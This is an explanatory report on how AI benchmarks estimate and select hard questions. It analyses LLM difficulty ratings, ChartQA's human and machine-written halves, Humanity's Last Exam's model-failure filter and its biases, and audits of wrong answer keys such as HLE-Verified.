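Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, got similar results with 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam. For the true difficulty, they used the exam's official item response theory (IRT) figures, which estimate how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They tested ten models with up to eight prompt wordings each. With the best wording for each model, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

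All ten models underestimated the difficulty. On a ten-point scale, ratings from OpenAI's o3 were about three points too low on average, and those from most of the others were about one point too low. Adding a constant to the ratings can remove this bias, but it can't improve the ranking of the questions. Before correction, even the smallest typical error, 1.40 points, was larger than the 1.19-point error from giving every question the average difficulty.

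ENEM also offers some evidence about images, since 393 of the questions include a diagram, table, photograph or other visual. The models saw only text versions of these, which Brant and colleagues produced with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, deliberately leaving in minor mistakes. In 56 of 76 combinations of model and wording, the models' errors were significantly larger for questions with visuals. The subject may explain part of the increase, since about three quarters of those questions are in math and natural sciences, and the faulty transcriptions may explain another part. In math, students found the questions with visuals easier than the rest, but the models rated the two groups about equally difficult.

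Li and colleagues used only text and removed the SAT questions that depended on figures. So neither study shows how well a model can rate a MathVista question when given the picture.

Replacing a model's difficulty ratings with a professor's wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, note that earlier research found only moderate agreement between experts' difficulty estimates and students' results.

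Zhou, Liu and colleagues had models take the test in the role of particular students, then calculated difficulty from the answers. Li and colleagues had earlier asked models to act as weak, average or strong students, but this typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhou, Liu and colleagues defined the students more specifically. They divided fraction subtraction into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each imaginary student had mastered. Since a student either has or lacks each skill, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible profiles.

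With no profile, the difficulty ranking from Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.24 with the ranking from 536 real middle-school students. The correlation rose to 0.86 with profiles drawn at random, and to 0.90 with profiles in the same proportions as among the real students.

But the test had only 15 questions on one narrow topic, and researchers had already worked out which skills it required. The questions are also decades old and publicly available, so they may have been in the models' training data. To use the method on a benchmark like MMMU, someone would have to list the skills required for every part of 30 college subjects.

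### Rating questions against written scales

The best case for automatic labels comes from research that breaks difficulty into narrower judgements. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for what a question demands of the solver, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and the time a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for every level. A puzzle about what a character falsely believes may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

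GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 text questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 labels. To check the labels, five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's labels and that consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales and averaged 0.86.

The 0.86 is compatible with the 0.28 that Li and colleagues found. They compared the models' ratings with how students actually did, whereas the 0.86 measures agreement with other raters, who may misjudge the same questions as the model. The range of questions also matters, because a mixture of simple date calculations and olympiad mathematics is easier to rank than a set of medical questions all written for the same students. The detailed descriptions and examples probably helped as well.

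Besides the labels' agreement with people, there is evidence from how well they predict models' results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used the labels to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. On tasks and benchmarks it wasn't trained on, their predictor did better than predictors that used the text of the questions without the scales, so the labels must have something to do with difficulty for models.

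The scales also allow a different kind of score. For each scale, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the level of demand, $k$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $a$ is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, based on questions on which it averaged 62%. Adding copies of the hardest questions to that set would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because ability, unlike an ordinary benchmark score, doesn't depend on the mix of questions.

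These results cover only text. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the same text-only collection of labelled questions. For MathVista or MMMU, the scales would need levels for visual demands, such as picking one line out of a crowded graph, and a new check against human raters.

Developers already use models to label the difficulty of image questions, though for training data rather than exams. *OMNITHOUGHTVIS* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to score training examples from 1, for recognising an object or colour, to 5, for abstract reasoning or complex scenes. Of the 1.8 million examples kept, 99.7% scored 2, 3 or 4, so in practice the scale had three levels. Selecting examples that scored at least 4 produced better small models than selecting by the quality of the answers. The labels are therefore useful for choosing training data,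 but they may not be accurate enough to define the tiers of an exam.

### Questions written by people and by software

Software also generated some of MathVista's questions. Three of its source datasets, FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA, consist of template-generated questions about charts. In another source, ChartQA, people wrote half of the questions and a language model generated the other half, so the two can be compared within a single benchmark.

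Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write 9,608 questions about real charts for *ChartQA*. They asked for questions that required at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison, or that referred to visual features, such as the colour of a line. A second worker then answered each question, and this answer matched the first worker's exactly in 61% of cases. When the researchers checked a sample and allowed for typing errors and different wording, about 79% matched. Where the two answers differed, the researchers chose the correct one.

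The researchers generated the other 23,111 questions with T5, an early language model from Google. T5 extracted possible answers from human-written summaries of charts on the statistics website Statista, then generated a question for each answer. A filter removed any question whose answer didn't appear in the chart's data table. In a manual check of 1,250 of the remaining questions, 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct. The researchers removed invalid questions from the test set by hand.

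The test set has 1,250 questions of each kind. The models in the table are all small and outdated by today's standards, but the gap between the two halves is still instructive.

| Accuracy (%) | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | 29.6 | 61.4 |
| T5 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| VL-T5 | 26.2 | 56.9 |
| VL-T5, trained on PlotQA and then ChartQA | 40.1 | 63.6 |
| VisionTaPas, trained on PlotQA only | 25.1 | 38.8 |
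| VL-T5, trained on PlotQA only | 22.1 | 19.8 |

VisionTaPas, the strongest model without extra training, scored 32 points higher on the machine-written questions. The two halves differ in several other ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that software writes easier questions than people do.

The most important difference is probably the type of question. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% required a combination of operations, and only 13% were simple lookups of a value. The filter pushed the machine-written half toward lookups, because an answer that has to appear in the data table can't be a sum or a difference, except by coincidence. *Chart Question Answering* (2022), a survey of the field, also notes that few of the machine-written questions need visual reasoning about parts of the chart.

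The machine-written half also uses different charts from the human-written half. Its charts all come from Statista, and 89% are bar charts. The human-written half draws on four websites, and 65% of its charts are bar charts. Pie charts, where the software often misread the data, make up 14% of the charts in the human-written half and 1% in the machine-written half.

Finally, the models had more practice with machine-written questions, since ChartQA's training data contain 20,901 of them and 7,398 human-written ones. When Masry and colleagues trained VL-T5 and VisionTaPas on PlotQA alone, so that they had seen neither kind, VL-T5's advantage on machine-written questions disappeared and VisionTaPas's shrank from 32 points to 14. Much of the gap may therefore have come from training rather than from the questions themselves.

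Machine-written questions still tend to be easier when compared with more closely matched human-written ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares human-written text benchmarks with versions that language models generated. People often rated the generated questions as more valid, but models scored higher on them. The paper suggests that the generated questions may follow regular patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. In one benchmark, the human-written questions were also considerably longer.

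Students can find machine-written questions nearly as difficult as human-written ones. In *From Human Days to Machine Seconds* (2022), students rated questions for a machine learning course. Human-written questions averaged 2.85 in difficulty and machine-written ones 2.55, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The students mistook 55% of the machine-written questions for human work.

Newer models write much harder questions than T5 could, and *CHIMERA* (2026) compares problems written by two of them with problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sets of three math or physics problems by quality, without being told the sources. Each set had one problem from HLE, one from GPT-5 and one from Gemini 3 Pro. Both judges gave the AI-written problems higher average scores. However, the judges came from the same two companies as the models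 that wrote those problems. They also ranked quality rather than difficulty, which HLE's entry test selected for, and a clear, well-posed problem can still be easy.

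## Choosing questions that models fail: Humanity's Last Exam

Difficulty ratings based on teachers' judgments, step counts or language models are only estimates of how hard a question will be for an AI model. The direct way to find out is to test the question on some models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this with every question for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and rejected those that the models could answer. This model-failure filter makes an exam very hard for the models used in the test, but a question can also pass because it is obscure or badly written, or because the models happened to get it wrong.

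### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

To attract questions, Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions were listed earlier. The nearly 1,000 contributors came from over 500 institutions in 50 countries.

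Before submission, software tested each question on several leading models. Questions with images went to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions went to those four and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which can't read images. GPT-4o then compared each response with the contributor's answer.

A question that required an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. If four models guess at random on a question with five options, all four will be wrong only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$), so requiring every model to fail would reject most of the questions that the models could answer only by guessing. Allowing one correct answer would keep 82% of them.

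That is the rule in the paper's appendix. The main text says the models must do worse than random guessing on average, while Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, describes a limit of "up to random chance". If one of four models correctly answers an image question with five options, the average score is 25%, which is above the 20% expected by chance. The question could therefore pass under the appendix rule but fail under the other two.

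Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. An attempt wasn't always a new question, since contributors could revise one that a model had solved. Phan and colleagues encouraged them to revise a question, for instance by changing the number of options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Human review reduced the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates, according to the paper's *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers published 2,500 questions, one for every 28 attempts, and kept others in a private set. Contributors sent in thousands more after the launch, and these supplied a second private set.

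### What the reviewers looked for

Phan and colleagues recognised that a question could defeat models without testing any advanced knowledge, so they added two rounds of review by people.

In the first round, each question received one to three reviews from reviewers who chose questions in their own fields. Reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and suggested improvements. Questions had to be original and have a single, objectively correct answer. They usually had to be at graduate level, but a simpler question was acceptable if the model had failed it. A score of 3 was for questions that were challenging enough but didn't need graduate-level knowledge. A question might therefore count as hard enough mainly because models had failed it in the entry test, even if it didn't require expertise.

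Each review was expected to take three to five minutes. Reviewers checked whether the answer made sense but didn't have to verify it if that would take more than five minutes, which let some wrong answers into the key. They also had to check that the model's response was wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct responses.

In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers scored questions from 0 to 6. A 5 meant that the question was good enough for HLE, and a 6 meant that it was among the best in its category. A 3, labelled "Easy questions models got wrong", was for questions that were very basic, that a simple web search would answer, or that were only artificially difficult, such as long calculations that anyone with a calculator could do. The models had no calculator, search engine or means of running code, so these questions would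 have tested their lack of tools.

This category is the main safeguard against questions that are hard only for machines. Phan and colleagues don't report how many questions received each score, so it is difficult to judge how well the safeguard worked. A reviewer with five minutes can recognise a trivial question in their own field, but will find it harder to tell whether a specialised question is deep or just obscure.

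### Why so few questions have images

First-round reviewers were also supposed to have images converted to text where possible, on the grounds that this often helps models answer correctly. This advice is probably one reason only about 14% of the public questions need an image.

MMMU's transistor question gives all its numbers in the circuit diagram. If it had been submitted to HLE, a reviewer following the advice could have asked the contributor to list the components and connections in words. The question would then test only electronics, and it would no longer qualify if the models could solve it. The advice therefore tends to remove questions that are difficult only because models misread the picture, but it leaves those with images that words can't easily replace, such as microscope slides.

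The entry test may have had the opposite effect, since four models had to fail an image question, while six had to fail a text question. Phan and colleagues don't report what share of the original submissions included images, so the size of either effect is unknown. But the 14% figure clearly isn't an estimate of how often experts need images in their work.

The image questions weren't noticeably harder than the text-only questions for the models at launch. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the whole exam and 2.3% on the text-only questions, which implies roughly 5% on the image questions. By the same calculation, o1 scored about 9% on the image questions, compared with 7.8% on the text-only ones. These estimates are rough because there are only about 350 image questions.

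### Scores at launch

Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the finished exam, including four that they had used in the entry test.

| Model | Used in entry test | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
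| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4 | 80 |

The best score came from o3-mini, which OpenAI released after the main round of collection. On the text questions, it led o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in math and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but it did no better than o1 in the humanities. Math makes up 41% of HLE, so a model that improves mainly in math can raise its overall score a lot.

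Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Each model gave a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer. A well-calibrated model would be right on about half of the answers it gave with 50% confidence. Calibration errors of 73% to 89% mean that the models were usually very confident and wrong.

Some of that overconfidence comes from the way the questions were chosen. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so its confidence is accurate. A filter based on this model removes those 800 questions and keeps the 200 it got wrong, all answered with 80% confidence. On the remaining questions, the model looks very overconfident, and so will other models that fail them. We therefore can't use HLE's calibration errors to judge how far to trust a model's confidence on ordinary questions.

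### Failing by bad luck

The four models from the entry test scored 2.7% to 8.0% on the exam, even though they had failed almost every question in that test. This is because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve it.

Take an exact-answer question that each of four models solves 30% of the time. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is

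$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

About a quarter of such questions would pass the entry test. The test doesn't change the questions or the models, so on a retest each model would still solve 30% of the questions that passed. With six models, the number used for text questions, 12% would pass, and each model would again solve 30% of those on a retest.

A real pool of submissions contains questions of many kinds. If $p_i$ is the chance that a model solves question $i$, and four equally good models do the filtering, the expected retest score is

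$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^4}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^4}$$

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 questions, the models solve 5,000 of them 90% of the time, 3,000 of them 30% of the time, and the other 2,000 never. About 2,720 questions pass the filter because every model fails them: almost none from the first group, 720 from the second and all 2,000 from the third. On a retest of these questions, the models would score 8% without having improved, and so would a new model of the same strength.

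Phan and colleagues kept such questions rather than filter more aggressively. They warn that the true floor for models' scores is unknown and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A rise from 3% to 6% could occur because the second model is better or because it wasn't used in the entry test. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives margins of ±0.6 points for GPT-4o and ±1.1 for o1.

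In the 30% example, every failure is bad luck. At the other extreme, four models might all correctly answer the same 30% of a group of questions and never solve the rest. Then 70% of the group would pass, and the models would score zero on the retest. Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. In one case, two models from different companies agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

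HLE's launch scores are consistent with a mix of questions, most of which the models couldn't solve and some on which they had been unlucky. The multiple-choice questions also contributed to the scores, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports higher accuracy on those than on exact-answer questions. Guessing on them could earn up to 4.8% overall, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored, so a score of 3% or 4% is weak evidence of a model's ability.

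### What the filter is good for

The filter rejected about 57,000 of the attempts before expert review. Reviewing each of them once, at three to five minutes, would have taken experts 2,850 to 4,750 hours, mostly on questions that models could already answer.

Choosing questions that models fail leaves room for scores to rise, unlike a saturated exam such as MMLU. Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that an exam of a few thousand questions can usually detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. Writing harder questions is less work than building an exam that large.

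Hard questions help distinguish models only if some models can solve them. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, or about 68 of 2,500 questions, so at launch most of the exam did not distinguish it from other weak models. Those questions became useful as models improved, starting almost immediately with o3-mini.

HLE was also hard for models that were not used in the entry test. Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 all scored below 9%. Phang, Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), where they filtered four text datasets with each of 18 language models. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered the scores of all the others. On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest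 model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

### Bias against the models in the test

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering was unfair to the model used as the filter. Almost every model dropped several places in the rankings when it filtered the questions, and none rose. The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of that change was noise, because the strongest filters left all the scores on two of the datasets within about ten points of each other.

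Their method differs from HLE's in that it trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that the classifiers answer easily. A closer precedent is *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which paid annotators wrote questions to fool a particular model, and other people checked that the answers were right. Phang and colleagues also tested models on this dataset. RoBERTa-Large, the model that the annotators had tried to fool in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. They draw only a tentative conclusion because there are so few datasets of this type.

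HLE shows signs of the same bias. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision scored 5.5% on Scale AI's April 2025 leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025). That is about twice GPT-4o's 2.7% in the HLE paper, although Llama was the weaker model on most other exams. Claude 3 Opus scored 4.2%, level with the newer and generally better Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the leaderboard used an earlier version of the question set. But Llama also beat o1-mini, another model from the entry test, when both appeared on the same leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Llama scored 5.5% and o1-mini 4.1%, though their margins of error overlap slightly.

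A hypothetical example shows how a filter can produce such results. Models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the filter removes every question A answered correctly, the exam consists of the 200 that A got wrong. B will answer about 160 of these correctly and score 80%, while A will score close to zero. Most of the 200 questions that B got wrong are missing from the exam because A answered them correctly.

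Bowman and Dahl object to model-failure filters largely for this reason. A model can do well on a filtered exam by making fewer mistakes than the filtering model or just by making different ones, so the exam rewards models that are "different without being better". They add that a filter can remove whole skills that the filtering model has mastered, even if the task requires them. In their view, failure by current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

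Phang and colleagues suggest that using several models should reduce the bias. A question is then included only if all of them fail it, so selection doesn't depend on a single model's weaknesses. HLE used six models for text questions and four for the others, but four of the six came from OpenAI, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. Phang and colleagues also recommend against measuring an exam's difficulty with the models that filtered it. By that standard, the scores of Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, from 3.0% to 13.4%, are the better guide to how hard HLE was at launch.

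### Odd questions and missing easy ones

Models also fail questions that don't require expert knowledge. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course in October 2025 for questions that people find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. The resulting 235 tasks include counting objects in a picture, writing text of an exact length and drawing a dog with five legs. Nearly all of them would have met at least the spirit of an entry test like HLE's at the time, and none requires a degree.

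Failures like these can also disappear quickly. A model-failure filter selects questions that certain models couldn't answer at a certain time, which for HLE was late 2024. When Santelmo and colleagues tested models from 2026, GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text-only questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on those questions and got 67% on the ones with images.

HLE used reviewers to remove easy questions, but its guidelines allowed difficult trivia, including some about films and television. One published sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An ornithologist may need real expertise to answer that, but another excellent ornithologist may never have come across the fact, so a model's wrong answer is weak evidence that it doesn't understand bird anatomy.

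Filters can also favour questions on which people disagree. In two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues used, five people had labelled each question. Stronger filtering models left a higher share of questions with low agreement among these labellers. Those questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The same risk exists in HLE, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

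HLE has no easy questions to show where a weak model stands. MMMU's easy items showed that LLaVA-1.5 could do some of the simpler work. Of two models that score 3% on HLE, one might be able to pass most undergraduate exams while the other might struggle with high-school physics. HLE was designed to measure the strongest models, so comparing weaker ones requires another test.

### Questions that a web search can answer

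After the release, Phan and colleagues also removed questions whose answers were easy to look up. They tested the questions on search and non-search versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models. If a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, they marked the question as potentially searchable. People then checked each marked question and removed it if they could easily find the answer with a web search.

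The same randomness that affects the entry test made the manual check necessary. A model that solves a question 30% of the time will fail without search and then succeed with it 21% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.3$), even if search doesn't help.

Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same before and after searchable questions were removed. This is unsurprising because the models had no access to search and had probably failed most of those questions. Removing them would, if anything, raise scores slightly. The similar scores are therefore little evidence of how many questions were searchable, and the paper doesn't give the number.

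The filter also kept questions whose answers the search models of the time couldn't find, even if a more persistent system could. The reviewers' guidelines explicitly allowed questions whose answers appear in research papers, journals or books, provided that a simple search didn't reveal them. A later model that can search and read hundreds of papers may find some of those answers without working them out, so its score isn't comparable with the launch scores, which models achieved without tools.

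## Wrong answers in the answer key

When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, and the question looks harder than it is. Most large exams contain some questions like this. Selecting questions that models fail makes them more common, because a wrong key reliably makes every model fail.

### How a filter for hard questions collects faulty ones

HLE admits a question only if the models it is tested on fail to give the contributor's answer. Suppose a contributor swaps two digits and gives 3.57 volts as the answer to a circuit problem when the correct value is 3.75. A model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong, as will a model that makes any other mistake, so the question is rejected only if a model happens to answer 3.57. Questions with wrong answers in the key therefore get in nearly every time, even when the models can solve them and a correct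 key would have kept them out.

Let $f$ be the share of submitted questions that are faulty, and assume that all of them pass. Let $s$ be the probability that a sound question passes. After the filter, the faulty share is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)s}$$

With $f$ = 5% and $s$ = 15%, this comes to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.15} \approx 0.26$$

So a pool in which 5% of the questions are faulty becomes an exam in which about a quarter are. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for HLE, but 5% is plausible. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked by hand 5,700 questions from MMLU, which was built without a model-failure filter, and estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain errors.

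Better filtering models make the problem worse, because fewer sound questions get past them. If $s$ falls to 5% and $f$ stays the same, just over half of the questions that pass are faulty.

The denominator is the overall pass rate, which for HLE was about 19% of attempts. Each 1% of attempts that were faulty would therefore have made up more than 5% of the questions that passed. This estimate is rough because some attempts were new versions of the same question.

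Human review can remove some of the faulty questions. If reviewers catch half of those in the first example and keep all the sound ones, the faulty share falls from 26% to 15%. But Phan and colleagues let HLE's reviewers skip any check that would take more than five minutes, and many research-level solutions would take longer than that to check. A reviewer who sees a plausible explanation next to a model's conflicting answer may well assume that the model is wrong.

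People who correct benchmarks use the same effect to find errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This is an efficient way to find wrong answers in the key, but it can't show how common they are across the benchmark, and the paper gives no overall error rate.

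### How often experts dispute HLE's answers

After HLE's launch, its organisers invited the public to report errors in a "bug bounty" that ended on 21 March 2025. Phan and colleagues removed the questions with confirmed errors and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in early April.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, judging by the published literature. It combined AI analysis with human review to reach this figure, then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

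The organisers had also run their own audits. Phan and colleagues had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The results pointed to common weaknesses, such as answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions. A second audit, on a new sample of 200, gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

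Phan and colleagues had several reviewers examine each question in biology, chemistry and health, the subjects closest to FutureHouse's, and found about 18% disagreement. The rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could therefore come from how many reviewers have to object.

Simple arithmetic shows why that rule matters so much. Suppose three reviewers check a question whose key is correct, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one does so is

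$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

The chance that two or more do is below 1%. So an exam with a perfect key could have a 14% disagreement rate under the first rule and almost none under the second.

Phan and colleagues give several other reasons not to equate disagreement with error. Sometimes one reviewer settled the answer with an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers looked for published support for an answer instead of comparing the options.

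The point about laboratory experience is only a partial defence. An answer that only its author can confirm may well be correct, but under HLE's guidelines, questions were supposed to have a single, objectively correct answer. If other specialists can't establish the answer, we learn little from a model's failure to give it.

Disagreement can also understate the number of errors. Reviewers may accept a wrong answer because they share the author's misconception, or because the explanation looks convincing and they don't work through it. The true share of wrong keys could be higher or lower than 15.4%.

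### HLE-Verified

The most thorough recheck of HLE comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 public questions into three groups:

- 668 (27%) that they judged sound and kept as they were
- 1,143 (46%) that they revised
- 689 (28%) that they left marked as uncertain

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which highlighted questions where they strongly disagreed with the key. Alibaba's own experts then kept a question unchanged only if they found no fault in its wording or answer.

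The second stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models generated others, and the internal experts chose or combined them. The repairs were supposed to change as little as possible and preserve what the question was meant to test.

Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle the questions in the uncertain group, so adding the last two groups together doesn't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. The uncertain group includes questions from fields where answers are hard to verify. Among the questions that weren't kept in the first stage, Zhai and colleagues rated 37% of the mathematics answers as invalid, but rated most answers in engineering and the humanities as uncertain.

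Many of the revisions also have no effect on scores, because they change only the explanation. The number that do can be estimated from the results. If a share $c$ of the questions had its wording or answer changed, and scores on the rest stayed the same, then

$$\text{gain on the whole exam} = c \times \text{gain on the changed questions}$$

For GPT-5.2, this gives $c = 9.95 / 38.04 \approx 26\%$. Four of the other six models give nearly the same figure, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. The scores cover only text-only questions, but if the questions with images changed at the same rate, about 650 of the 1,143 revisions affected the wording or the answer, and about 490 affected only the explanation.

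Even 26% isn't the share of wrong answers, because some changes to the wording corrected notation or formatting. Notation and formatting problems account for about 95% of the wording faults in the revised computer science questions.

The table gives the scores that Zhai and colleagues report, averaged over five attempts per question. The last column is an estimate for the other questions, based on $c$ = 26%.

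| Accuracy (%) | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 36 |
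| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. Zhai and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign that faulty questions had made the models look less capable than they were.

The low scores before the changes add little to that case, because any group of questions with wrong keys will have low scores when correct answers are marked wrong. The models' high scores after the changes need explaining.

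All seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others, and the difference was largest for the weaker models. Estimated scores range from 24% to 48% on the other questions, but only from 43% to 52% on the repaired ones.

Selecting questions that models answered incorrectly could produce this pattern. Many of these questions may have entered HLE because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. With the keys corrected, they would be ordinary questions that weaker models can answer too. Scores on the repaired questions also look somewhat better by comparison because the other questions include the uncertain group, which probably still contains wrong keys.

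But the same pattern could arise if the repairs favoured the answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues gave a model the original question, answer and explanation, with earlier models' responses as evidence, and asked it to work out the correct answer. In another step, a model chose among up to three candidate repairs. Experts made the final decision, but if they favoured an answer that several models shared, scores would rise whether or not it was correct.

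Agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is correct. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions with images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Pairing their answers to different questions at random would have given 26% or 27%.

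A better test of HLE-Verified would be to give the repaired questions to specialists who hadn't seen the models' answers or the new key. Until someone does that, the printed examples are the best evidence, and some of them are easy to check.

One concerns an exciton, an electron in a semiconductor bound to the positively charged gap it has left behind. The original solution confused several different energies and ended up with a negative value for one that has to be positive. The revised figures fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, in which the binding energy at level $n$ is

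$$E_n = \frac{R}{(n - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

where $R$ is a constant for the material. An energy of 2 eV (electronvolts) at the first level means that $R$ is 0.5 eV, so the energy at the third level is $0.5 / 2.5^2 = 0.08$ eV, as in the revised answer.

Another repair is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words and a target model accept or reject them. The question was what share of the words the target should accept if the same model does both jobs as a check on the software. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips perform the two models' calculations slightly differently, so the results don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had run this check on real hardware could defend the original answer. At the very least, the question should have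 specified whether it was about theory or practice.

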